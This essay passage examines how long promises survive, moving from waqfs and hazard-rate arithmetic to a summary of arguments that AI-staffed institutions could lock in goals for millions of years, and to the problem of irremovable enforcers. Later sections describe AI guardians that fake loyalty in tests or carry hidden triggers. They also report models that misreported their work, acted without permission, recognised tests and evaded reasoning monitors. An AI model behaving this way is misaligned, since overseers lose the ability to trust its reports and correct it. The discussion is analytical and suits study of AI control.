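Alcor and some similar organisations now collect the money in advance and put part of it into a separate fund for long-term storage. If storage costs $2,000 a year and the fund earns 2% a year after inflation, $100,000 will pay for it indefinitely. If the return falls to 1%, the fund runs out after about 70 years. This arrangement deals fairly well with the cause of the Chatsworth failures, but it leaves the patients with no one to complain on their behalf if the trustees grow careless. They are even worse off than the beneficiaries of a waqf, who could at least go to a judge.

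American nuclear waste regulators plan for custody to fail. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1985 standards for the most dangerous wastes require a repository to limit releases for 10,000 years, but anyone assessing whether a site will meet them may count on guards, fences and maintenance for only the first 100 years after disposal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the same 100-year limit for low-level waste sites in 1982. After those 100 years, safety has to come from the rock, the containers and the choice of site.

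The 100-year figure is a cautious planning rule, not an estimate based on measurements of how long institutions last. But it does show that people legally responsible for a very long promise planned to rely on institutions for a century and then on physical barriers that need no custodian. The landowner has no real equivalent to those barriers, because nothing about a tree stops someone from cutting it down.

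### The arithmetic of survival

An institution's hazard rate is the chance per year that it fails, given that it has survived so far. If the rate *h* never changes, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. At 1% a year, 37% of institutions survive a century, but only about 0.004% survive a thousand years.

The measured rates are worse than this. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied the written constitutions of independent states since 1789 and estimated that half are gone within about 19 years, a hazard rate of about 3.6% a year. The cash waqfs, a fifth of which survived a century, had an average rate of about 1.6% a year.

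| Hazard rate per year | Survive 100 years | Survive 300 years | Survive 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (constitutions) | 2.6% | 0.002% | almost none |
| 1.6% (cash waqfs) | 20% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

To have a 90% chance of lasting until 2326, the landowner's institution would need an annual failure rate of about 0.035%, roughly a hundredth of the rate for constitutions. An even chance of lasting a million years requires an annual rate of about 0.00007%. At that rate, a thousand such institutions would together have about one failure every 1,400 years.

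Promises made under a constitution can outlast it. France has had many constitutions since 1789, and many property deeds have outlived several of them. The figure for constitutions therefore probably overstates the risk to any one deed. An institution can also survive while its promise fails. The Haseki Sultan complex's money began going to the rich, but a count of surviving institutions would still include the complex as a success.

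The table also assumes that institutions fail independently, but sometimes they do not. In 1839 a single decree put all the Ottoman waqfs under government control. A founder who had divided her property among ten waqfs would have lost control of all ten on the same day. Spreading assets protects against a dishonest manager or a bad investment, but protects against a government only if some of the assets are in another country.

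### Why old institutions look safer than they are

People who are optimistic about long promises often point to institutions such as Merton College, Oxford. Its founder's statutes date from 1264, and Kuran cites a legal scholar who thought they could have passed for a waqf deed if written in Arabic. Merton's survival is not strong evidence that its hazard rate was below 1% a year. An institution with that rate has only about a one in 2,100 chance of lasting 762 years, but people founded thousands of monasteries, hospitals, guilds and colleges in medieval Europe, so one or two would probably have lasted this long by luck even if they all had that rate.

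This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that remain. Avoiding it requires listing everything founded in some period and counting how many survived, as the studies of constitutions and cash waqfs did. A founder who copies Merton's statutes may be copying something that helped the college last, or the college may just have been lucky.

The hazard rate may also fall with age, partly because fragile institutions tend to fail sooner, which lowers the average rate among the survivors even if no institution becomes safer. Suppose half of all new institutions are fragile and fail at 5% a year, while the other half are sturdy and fail at 0.5%. The average rate starts at 2.75% and falls to about 0.9% among the survivors after 50 years and about 0.54% after 100.

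An institution may also become more reliable as it ages. Kuran argues that each ruler who left the waqfs alone made it harder for the next to seize them without seeming impious, and lenders to the British government grew more confident as payments continued to arrive. Constitutions provide weak evidence of the same effect. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that about a fifth reach the age of 50, which implies that about 3% end each year between ages 19 and 50, compared with 3.6% before then. That fall is so small that it could be explained entirely by weaker constitutions failing first.

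Age can also weaken a commitment. A deed that forbids apple trees does little harm at first but may do a great deal after two hundred years, when more people have reasons to evade or abolish it. Age seems to have affected the waqfs in both ways. Custom protected them more as they grew older, until outdated terms and evasion by their managers undermined that custom.

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long an institution will last when one knows only its age. If one meets it at a random point in its life, the chance that it will last another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*), where *T* is its present age. An institution that is 300 years old would have an even chance of lasting 300 more, but only a 0.03% chance of lasting another million. A trust that the landowner founded last year would have about one chance in 300 of reaching 2326. The rule gives a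 poor answer when one knows more, for example that a charity is rich and well run, and it doesn't apply to an institution like Merton, picked because it is old. Still, it shows that very long promises would be unlikely to survive even if the hazard rate fell steadily with age.

### Four causes of failure

The failures in these cases have four main causes. Managers and tenants diverted the waqfs' income, and rulers later seized the waqfs themselves. The first cryonics vaults ran out of money, as would any endowment whose costs stayed above its returns. Changed circumstances left inns without merchants and Franklin's loan funds without apprentices.

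Removing one cause of failure often makes another worse. A large endowment is less likely to become insolvent but more tempting to a government in need of money, as the waqfs were. Strict instructions make it harder for managers to steal, but they stop honest managers from adapting. The English state avoided some of these difficulties because its creditors were alive, organised and close to power, so they could detect a breach and agree to new terms. A founder who wants her wishes to bind people centuries later usually cannot arrange for such creditors, but she can choose beneficiaries who will have reasons to defend the promise, which probably helps more than a longer deed.

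A singleton would be strong protection against seizure by anyone else. As a rough illustration of how much that alone would achieve, suppose that each of the four causes contributes 0.25 percentage points to a total hazard rate of 1% a year. Ending seizure would lower the total to 0.75% and raise the chance of lasting 300 years from about 5% to about 10%. An enforcer that also removed insolvency and the self-interest of trustees would raise it to 47%, with changed circumstances the only remaining danger.

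## How an automated institution could keep its purpose for millions of years

An institution with an even chance of lasting a million years can afford a failure rate of only about 0.00007% a year, and no human institution is known to have come close. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought released in 2023, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution staffed by AI systems could manage it. They make three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists:

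1. People could preserve a detailed description of almost any goal without losing information.
2. They could build an institution that competently pursues the goal until something outside stops it.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

These are claims about what people could build, and Finnveden and his co-authors discuss only briefly whether anyone will. The claims require AI systems only about as capable as humans, not superintelligent ones.

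### Why earlier regimes fell

No government has lasted anywhere near millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons past states changed or collapsed, and argue that each could disappear.

The first is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost completely given up guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign countries to invade it or for its citizens to compare it with.

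Rulers also die, and their successors often want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems wouldn't age, and if one were destroyed, a copy could replace it. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so immortality alone would do little to prolong a regime.

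New technology can change values as well. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop changing values in this way once people had invented every major technology. It could also stop earlier if a coalition already dominated the world and could build as many loyal AI workers as it liked, because such a coalition would be very hard to overturn, even with a new invention.

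The last cause is rebellion, which often succeeds because soldiers join it or refuse to stop it. AI soldiers that shared the institution's goal would do neither, and the institution could defeat a revolt by anyone else if it were strong enough.

This is a good reply to the claim that history rules out very stable institutions. But ending foreign intervention would take a world government or something close to it, and an institution run by machines could also fail in ways that no human government has.

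### A mind that can be consulted

When the manager of Hurrem's soup kitchen had to decide in 1789 whether to hire a money changer, he could consult only her deed, not Hurrem herself. All written instructions have this weakness. The Bible still influences many people, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, but nobody can ask its authors about new technologies.

If engineers learn to copy a human brain into software (whole-brain emulation), an institution could store its founder's mind and consult it on such questions. Otherwise, it could keep an AI system that had discussed borderline cases with the founder at length and had enough records of her to predict what she would have thought about new ones.

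The landowner might spend much of 2026 telling such a system what she thinks about diseased trees, firebreaks and access roads. In 2326 the forest's managers could start it up, describe a beetle infestation and ask whether removing the affected trees counts as felling. They could then switch it off until the next hard case. Waqf founders had to choose between strict instructions, which went out of date, and discretion, which managers could abuse. The system could have wide discretion but, unlike a human manager, would have no relatives to employ or debts to pay.

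A copy of the landowner herself would be less suitable. Human goals are partly selfish, so two copies of her might each want the timber money, and human minds drift for many reasons unrelated to the job. Finnveden and his co-authors expect purpose-built AI systems to allow more control and to arrive sooner. They accept that a few values can't be locked in, such as the view that nobody should lock in any values.

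### Error correction and spare copies

A mind stored in a computer is a very long list of numbers, which faulty hardware can slowly corrupt. Error correction uses extra data to detect and repair the damage. The simplest method is to store several copies and accept the version most of them agree on. Finnveden and colleagues note that better methods can make errors as rare as one likes while lengthening a long message by only a fixed proportion.

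Computers can protect calculations too, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as many machines per step as one with a million. These methods work on digital data, which almost all AI systems already use.

The institution would also keep copies in many places, so that one earthquake could not destroy them all. Suppose it has ten data centres, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in any year. If nobody replaces them, there is about a 60% chance that all ten will be gone after 300 years. If the institution rebuilds each one before the next year begins, it loses everything only if all ten fail in the same year. The chance of that happening in a million years is about one in 100 trillion.

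This figure assumes the failures are independent. A world war could destroy all ten copies at once, much as one decree ended the independence of every Ottoman waqf. Copies therefore protect very well against local accidents, but worldwide disasters and deliberate attacks require other defences.

### Why alignment has to be solvable

The whole argument depends on alignment, because if the stored mind has the wrong goal, perfect copying preserves that goal. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that people currently know less about how to predict and control advanced AI systems than about how to predict and control each other. They still suspect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution.

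A dominant institution would face an easier version of the AI alignment problem than today's AI companies do. It would need only human-level systems. It could forbid competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. It could also accept imperfect alignment. For example, a system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction can misjudge a few borderline cases as long as it stops every flagrant violation.

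Even a slightly imperfect automated system may preserve a purpose better than a succession of people would. As a crude illustration, if each generation of the landowner's heirs passes on 95% of her purpose, about 60% of it is left after ten generations. A machine that captured only 90% of it in 2026 and never changed would be closer to her wishes in 2326 than those heirs would.

AI systems could also be more faithful than human trustees, who always have other desires, such as survival and status. Engineers could test a system in thousands of simulated emergencies and might learn to read its thoughts directly. An aligned system would still make mistakes, but it wouldn't deliberately undermine the institution. This matters because spare copies and repairs protect much better against accidents than against sabotage.

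Finnveden and his co-authors think that if people build many capable AI systems without solving alignment, misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world.

### How a goal could survive learning

Even an aligned AGI might change its goals as it learned, and one that guarded a forest for 300 years would have to learn about new diseases, laws and languages. If its goals were in a separate part of the program, the institution could protect that part and let the rest change. But human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed with everything else people know. If an AGI's goals are mixed with its knowledge in the same way, learning could shift them. Error correction wouldn't detect this, because every machine would be working properly.

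Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest giving the most power to systems that have changed the least. An institution guarding the forest could apply this in four steps:

1. Engineers test a guardian thoroughly and store a copy.
2. Working guardians patrol the forest. The institution often resets them to the tested state and passes on only the facts they need.
3. A supervisor that has learned less about the details approves important actions. It doesn't have to find the best plan, only to block disastrous ones.
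4. For a very important decision, the institution starts several fresh copies of the original judge, gives each the evidence in a different order and has them discuss it.

A judge's values are suspect if its verdict depends on which argument it hears first, if it clearly contradicts what the original said it wanted, or if a fresh copy, given a fair summary of its reasoning, is sure that it has broken a basic rule. But fair summaries are hard to write. For example, a fresh copy would condemn a guardian for burning forty acres unless the summary mentioned that this had stopped a much larger fire.

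The paper suggests that if the goal is complicated, most systems shouldn't interpret it themselves. They should try to do what a central group of judges would want, and ask when unsure. Testers could then check separately whether a system knows what the judges think and whether it intends to obey them. A single judge would be a dangerous point of failure, so the institution should have several, and they should settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

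If the judges never agree, a cautious institution could choose a safe but imperfect option, and train simpler systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the others.

### What a vote among copies can fix

Suppose each copy of a judge gets 1% of decisions wrong, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if any two of them err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

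3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

The table extends this to larger groups and to an institution that makes a thousand important decisions a year for a million years.

| Copies voting | Chance that the majority is wrong | Expected mistakes in a billion decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3 | 0.03% | 298,000 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9,900 |
| 13 | 0.0000000016% | 0.016 |

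With thirteen copies, there is less than a 2% chance of even one wrong decision in a million years.

Real copies would have the same design and the same records of the landowner, so their mistakes would not be independent. If one question in a thousand misled every copy, thirteen judges would make about a million mistakes, whereas independent judges would probably make none. A thousand judges would do no better. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting removes drift that is effectively random, and they suggest giving the copies slightly different backgrounds. They compare this to military rules that require two people to launch a nuclear weapon. Such a rule protects against one officer losing his mind, but not against a false order that both officers believe.

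A vote also can't detect a change of values that comes from learning new facts. Suppose the landowner wanted the forest left uncut partly to slow climate change, and every guardian votes to cut it down after learning that felling and replanting it would do more good. A fresh judge with her views from 2026 might object, but she might have changed her mind had she known the same facts. The institution has to decide whether to protect her instructions or her reasons for giving them, which it can't settle by counting votes.

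Shifting concepts cause a related problem, which Finnveden and his co-authors consider especially difficult. A system defines its goal using other concepts, and it's unclear what happens to the goal if those concepts change. For example, the landowner's deed protects a forest. If ecologists came to think of a forest as mainly a network of underground fungus, a guardian might let the trees die and believe it had kept the promise. Several fresh judges could rule on how the old word applies to the new theory, and they would probably agree, but nobody could be sure that their answer was what the landowner had meant.

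### Testing for disloyalty

A disloyal guardian could behave well in tests and wait for a real opportunity. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the testers would usually be at least as clever as the system, so they should be able to find and remove any detail that could reveal a simulation.

Testers can't fake every situation that might trigger disloyalty in the institution's systems. For example, a disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw the factors of a particular very large number. It could check them by multiplying, but finding them can be so hard that no tester could produce them. To guard against such triggers, the institution could watch its systems especially closely whenever something unprecedented appeared. It could also examine their internal calculations for signs of disloyalty.

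A human team could not come close to reading a large AI system in this way by hand, but many AGIs could share the work. A very rough estimate in the paper puts the cost of having a human-level system analyse all its own parts at between about a hundredth and a hundred times the cost of training it. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to spend heavily on transparency could eventually achieve a high degree of it.

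### Natural disasters and rivals

Only global disasters, which are rare, could threaten an institution with copies all over the world. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the main way a natural disaster could threaten civilisation everywhere is by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for a few years. An automated institution could prepare by building power stations that don't need sunlight. In a few billion years the Sun will expand and make Earth uninhabitable, so the institution would have to move into space before then.

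Human rivals would be a problem only if they could become strong enough to challenge the institution. A dominant institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, and could have the resources to watch anybody who might pose a threat. It might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival of similar strength or leaving to settle space that it didn't control.

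The institution would need to interfere much more in two situations. If its AI systems stayed loyal only if they never encountered certain ideas, it would have to stop people from inventing or spreading those ideas. If its most stable systems were less capable than the best that people could build, it would have to hold back AI research. Finnveden and his co-authors think it fairly likely that neither restriction would be necessary.

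Alien civilisations are the main exception, because they might already be stronger than the institution when it first meets them. In the best models, that meeting is billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour alien life. In about 150 billion years, space will have expanded so much that travellers could reach only a few dozen nearby galaxies. An institution that controlled all of those would never meet an outsider again.

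### Millions of years and trillions

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid, and are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but say they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology altogether if necessary. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel and no unexpected physical obstacles. Aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These estimates don't cover the chance that anyone will create such a society.

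Experience couldn't confirm such claims for a very long time. An institution with a failure rate of 0.7% a year would have an even chance of surviving its first century, but that rate is about 10,000 times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. Simulations could help, since digital institutions can run in parallel. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was low enough, engineers would need about 4.3 million simulated years without a failure, such as 10,000 institutions running for 430 years each. These simulations would still test only for the problems the engineers had thought to include.

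The institution wouldn't need to be reliable enough at the start to last millions of years. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Seventeen such terms add up to about 1.3 million years. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each term, it would have a 17% chance of surviving them all. At 99% per term, the chance would be 84%. Since each term is twice as long as the one before, the yearly failure rate would have to halve each time to keep the odds per term the same.

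### An AI-enforced constitution

MacAskill turns the argument into a four-step recipe for a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent:

1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give it the power to do so. It could run the country itself, or every military and police machine could obey the constitution, stop anyone from building machines that don't, and ask the AGI to settle disputes.
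3. Store copies of the AGI in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the AGIs now in charge of enforcement still have their original goals after everything they have learned.

He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. A single country could follow the same steps without ruling the world, and its constitution could last as long as the country kept a secure share of global power.

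The method depends heavily on the first step. If the AGI misunderstood the constitution, the second step would enforce the misunderstanding, the third would preserve copies of it, and the fourth would correct every other system to match it. Developers would therefore need a long trial period in which people could still change the original, but they might declare it finished too early.

### Rulers who never die and heirs made to order

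Values could also last because the people who hold them live on. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make very long lives possible, either by ending biological ageing or by copying minds into computers. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading himself, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies, so that the regime would never face a succession crisis or disloyal generals.

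Immortality probably provides less stability than a stored judge. The young nobleman with socialist ideals changed his mind within a couple of decades, and an immortal ruler would have far longer to change his. He would also need to prevent his own values from changing, or regularly consult an earlier copy of himself and follow its instructions.

People could also choose the values of whoever replaces them. MacAskill thinks most new minds will probably be AI systems with preferences chosen by their designers, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences. A ruler could then create subjects who sincerely approved of him, so he wouldn't need to spy on them. The landowner could have heirs who loved the forest as much as she did.

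An automated institution could keep its purpose without a dictator if each generation designed the next to agree with it. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work similarly. If so, moral progress would end once each generation designed its successors to share its views.

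Even without shared values, the groups that settle the stars first could keep them indefinitely if defending a star system turns out to be much easier than attacking one. The landowner's descendants could then hold their system without an enforcer, but nobody could stop them from breaking their promises inside it.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) argues that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, but it changes and "consistently rots". Hanson also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning couldn't affect. One of his readers added that firms age as founders leave and trade secrets get lost.

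A review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* raised an objection to which *AGI and Lock-in* has a fairly strong reply. It includes resets and supervisors precisely because an AGI might not have a separate module for its values. Software also decays when people replace the machines and other programs it works with, or alter it to keep up, though the original program usually stays the same. An institution that controlled its own computers could keep running the original on the hardware it was built for.

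But the institution can keep the original judge unchanged much more easily than it can keep everything the judge depends on unchanged. In the year 50,000, the judge would need other systems to explain the current language and laws, and perhaps what had happened to the forest, and those systems could have drifted. Several independent interpreters would reduce this risk, but they might all have learned from the same distorted history.

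Firms and cities are a weaker comparison, because their members come and go and have interests of their own. They also change because rivals would overtake them if they didn't. A dominant institution wouldn't face that pressure, but Hanson thinks one is unlikely to arise. He points out that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. In a world of many competing AI systems, those that didn't change might lose to those that did.

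Finally, Hanson notes that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and his co-authors largely agree, but competition that far off does not weaken their claim about millions of years.

### The price of stagnation

An institution that put enough weight on preventing drift could stop its systems and everyone else from studying new philosophical ideas. As Finnveden and colleagues observe, even incoherent values could then survive, because nobody would examine them closely enough to notice the incoherence. The institution could also halt technological and social change, so that its judges never faced a situation they hadn't already considered.

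Stopping the world's science may be the most reliable method they describe, but it would also require people to give up by far the most. They would never get medicines they hadn't already invented. If science stopped too early, nobody would be able to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. Stopping it to protect one forest would be absurd, and perhaps only a ban on something like civilisation-ending weapons could justify it.

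The institution could instead stop only its own guardians from learning. That would sacrifice much less, but the guardians would understand less of the world every year and depend more on others to explain it.

Philosophical reflection could also undermine the claim that people can lock in almost any goal. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that institutions that reflect deeply might all end up behaving similarly, whatever goals they start with. In that case, most goals could last only in institutions that refused to reflect.

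### Whether the guardians could be harmed

Resetting a human mind every month, or starting thousands of copies of it just to test their loyalty, would be monstrous. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that AI systems might also have interests that matter morally, and that an institution run this way could then be a moral catastrophe. They mostly set the question aside, noting that very different things might harm an AI than a human, and that people might be able to design systems that resets wouldn't hurt. They also want to know what unscrupulous people could do, whether or not it would be right.

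The possibility of harmless systems is a serious reply, but founders would need to know that they had built one. They would have much more reason to worry about a copy of a human founder. If the forest's managers started a copy of the landowner's mind for every beetle infestation, each copy might remember 2026 as yesterday, learn that everyone she loved was dead, answer a question about trees and then be shut down permanently. This is another reason to use a purpose-built judge and to start it as seldom as possible.

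### Goal drift in today's AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, keep the goals people give them. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal, then either exposed them to competing goals or had them pursue a different goal for a while as a means to the first. They followed the agents through more than 100,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a novel. All the agents tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and something in the environment pushed them the other way, though some resisted much better than others. The researchers also found evidence that agents became more likely to continue patterns in the record of a task as it grew longer, and that this contributed to the drift.

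More recent agents do better in some respects. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its behaviour and failed to return to the original goal. An agent's general tendency to obey higher-priority instructions was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift.

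This gives some support for resets, since a fresh copy that never sees the old record can't pick up bad habits from it. It also suggests that handing work to a new guardian is risky. The new guardian needs to know what has happened in the forest, but if the old one had started selling timber, its records could lead the new one to do the same. A supervisor who reads those records could be misled too.

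Neither study tests the full problem, because the drift occurred within a single long task. A guardian that kept learning for centuries could drift in other ways. But these agents' developers were not trying to build something that would last a million years, and the difference between older and newer agents shows that resistance to pressure can improve.

However, newer systems aren't better in every way. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe (Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*).

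Jain told CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. The forest's guardians would face the same trade-off. A guardian that asked the judges about every fallen branch would be useless in a storm. But one that never gave up might drain a neighbour's reservoir to put out a fire. A dominant institution could accept slower systems than OpenAI's customers would, which makes the trade-off easier to manage but doesn't remove it.

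OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

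The case for resets in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that testers can build simulations a guardian can't recognise and can eventually read its thoughts. Developers can't yet do either reliably. Until they can, an institution that resets its guardians to a tested state may be restoring a system that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

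## Power over an enforcer that nobody can remove

A power to dismiss the forest's guardians would be the obvious remedy if they turned out to be disloyal, but the landowner's heirs could also use it in 2200 to dismiss loyal guardians who were stopping them from selling the timber.

### The dilemma of the removable enforcer

The difficulty fits into a short argument:

1. Either the parties that an enforcer binds can remove it, or they can't.
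2. If they can, they can escape their commitments by removing it.
3. If they can't, they have no way to hold the enforcer to its own commitments.

Either way, somebody can break a promise and suffer nothing for it.

The World Trade Organization suffered because its enforcer could be removed. Its Appellate Body heard final appeals in trade disputes. Each case needed three judges, and every member government had to consent to each judge's appointment. The United States, which objected to many of the Body's rulings, blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 only one judge remained. After that, a government that lost a dispute could still appeal, but the Body had too few judges to hear the case.

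Requiring more parties to agree before they can remove the enforcer makes escape harder. Suppose five governments vote once a decade on whether to remove their common enforcer. Each has a 30% chance of voting to remove an honest enforcer and an 80% chance of voting to remove a corrupt one.

| Votes needed for removal | Chance per decade of removing an honest enforcer | Chance that an honest enforcer lasts 300 years | Chance per decade of removing a corrupt one |
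|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 0.5% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 39% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 93% | 33% |

A simple majority rule would almost certainly end the commitment long before 2326. A unanimity rule would probably preserve it, and would still give the governments about a 70% chance of removing a corrupt enforcer within three decades. Real governments would be less likely to preserve the commitment, because a famine or a war could make them all want to leave it at the same time. The rule also fails if a corrupt enforcer refuses to hold the vote, or to leave after losing it, and nobody is strong enough to force it out.

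### Hobbes's sovereign

Thomas Hobbes thought people should accept an enforcer they can't remove. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that agreements without a sword behind them are only words. People who can't trust each other should therefore agree among themselves to obey one sovereign, either a single ruler or an assembly. The sovereign enforces their agreements but makes none with them, so they can't depose it for breaking its word.

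Hobbes had a practical reason for this. If a king promised to govern in a certain way and a subject accused him of breaking the promise, they would need a judge to settle the dispute, or they would have to fight, which the sovereign was supposed to prevent. A judge who could punish the king would be the real sovereign, and people would then need another judge to restrain him, and so on forever. The king could not bind himself with a law either, because he could repeal it. "He that is bound to himself only is not bound," Hobbes wrote, and Schelling later gave the same reason why a promise to oneself has no force.

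Hobbes argued that even bad government is better than civil war, and that a king has reason to want prosperous subjects because his own wealth and strength come from theirs. John Locke disagreed in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), where he compared people who accept an absolute ruler for protection to people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but feel safe being eaten by lions.

Hobbes's argument that a ruler needs prosperous subjects would not apply to an automated enforcer. A king who ruins his subjects loses taxpayers and soldiers, but an enforcer run by machines needs neither. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them, and that AI could end this dependence without a coup. Hobbes's other argument, that even a bad sovereign is better than civil war, justifies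 an irremovable enforcer only if the alternative is as bad as civil war.

### Whether a supreme power can bind itself

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the idea that law is a set of orders a ruler gives to other people. In *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he pointed out that statutes often bind the legislators themselves. A member of Parliament who votes for a speed limit has to obey it too. Hart thought a promise was often a better comparison than an order. Someone who makes a promise binds herself, but only because people already accept a rule that promises create obligations.

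Hart then distinguished two ways in which a parliament could be all-powerful. If its omnipotence is *continuing*, it can make or repeal any law at any time, so it can never bind its successors. If its omnipotence is *self-embracing*, it can also permanently limit its own powers, but after that it is no longer all-powerful. Theologians had faced the same choice when they asked whether God could give up his omnipotence. Logic doesn't determine which kind of power a parliament has. British courts treated Parliament's power as continuing, and Hart regarded this as a fact about what judges and officials accept.

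In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales bound its successors by passing a law that nobody could abolish its upper house without a referendum, and that nobody could repeal this law without one either. A new government elected in 1930 got bills through both houses to repeal the law and abolish the upper house without a referendum. The courts blocked the bills, and the Privy Council in London upheld their decision in 1932. When the state held a referendum in 1961, voters kept the upper house.

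The 1929 law held because the New South Wales parliament was not supreme. A British statute of 1865 required colonial legislatures to follow whatever procedures their earlier laws had set for changing their constitutions, and the judges who applied it didn't answer to the new majority.

A singleton would have no such statute or judges above it. With continuing power, it could promise to guard the forest and later repeal the promise, whereas self-embracing power would let it make the promise legally permanent. But on Hart's account, the most basic legal rules exist only because officials accept them, and every official with real power would be part of the singleton. Even a legally permanent promise would therefore last only as long as the singleton chose to treat it as binding.

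It could also bind itself physically, as Ulysses did, for example by destroying all its machines that could enter the forest. But it might then be unable to stop anyone else from cutting the trees. If it gave up enough force to make all its promises safe, it would no longer be a singleton.

### Goals, divided powers and inspection

The founders could instead try to build an enforcer that wants to keep its terms. It could still cut down the forest on any day of the 300 years, so the landowner would be relying on it never wanting to. This approach assumes that the founders can specify the right goals and keep them from drifting, and that the founders themselves are honest. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on competition and the long-run future, Assadi says that humanity would count as having chosen its future if "some group of humans" once decided what goals to give AGI systems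 that then kept them. Under this definition, the group could be only a dozen people.

Another option is to divide authority within the enforcer. One part could keep the records, another could judge breaches, and a third could command the machines that impose penalties. James Madison defended the American constitution's separation of powers in 1788 by arguing that each branch's ambition would check the others'. The division of power between Crown and Parliament after 1688 had already helped English lenders trust the state.

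The method assumes that the branches stay rivals and that none can absorb the rest. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Nazi paramilitaries surrounded the building and the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding, but formally one branch had handed its power to another. Branches staffed by copies of one AI system might do the same without intimidation, because a fault or hidden loyalty in one would probably be in all of them. A different, independent team would have to build each branch.

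Hobbes thought that divided powers destroy each other. The long peace inside many constitutional states suggests he was too pessimistic, but those states also face pressure from voters, creditors and other countries. A singleton's branches would have to restrain each other with much less outside help.

Openness to inspection would let outsiders examine the enforcer's code, records and decisions. This helps only if they can understand what they see and somebody can act on it. A government that needs votes or loans may change course when newspapers expose its wrongdoing, but a singleton could carry on even if its crimes were fully public. Inspection is therefore most useful while the enforcer is still weak and the parties can refuse to switch it on. After that, it helps mainly if the inspectors report to a branch of the enforcer that can halt the others, so inspection and division into branches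 work better together than separately.

### Capture before the enforcer starts work

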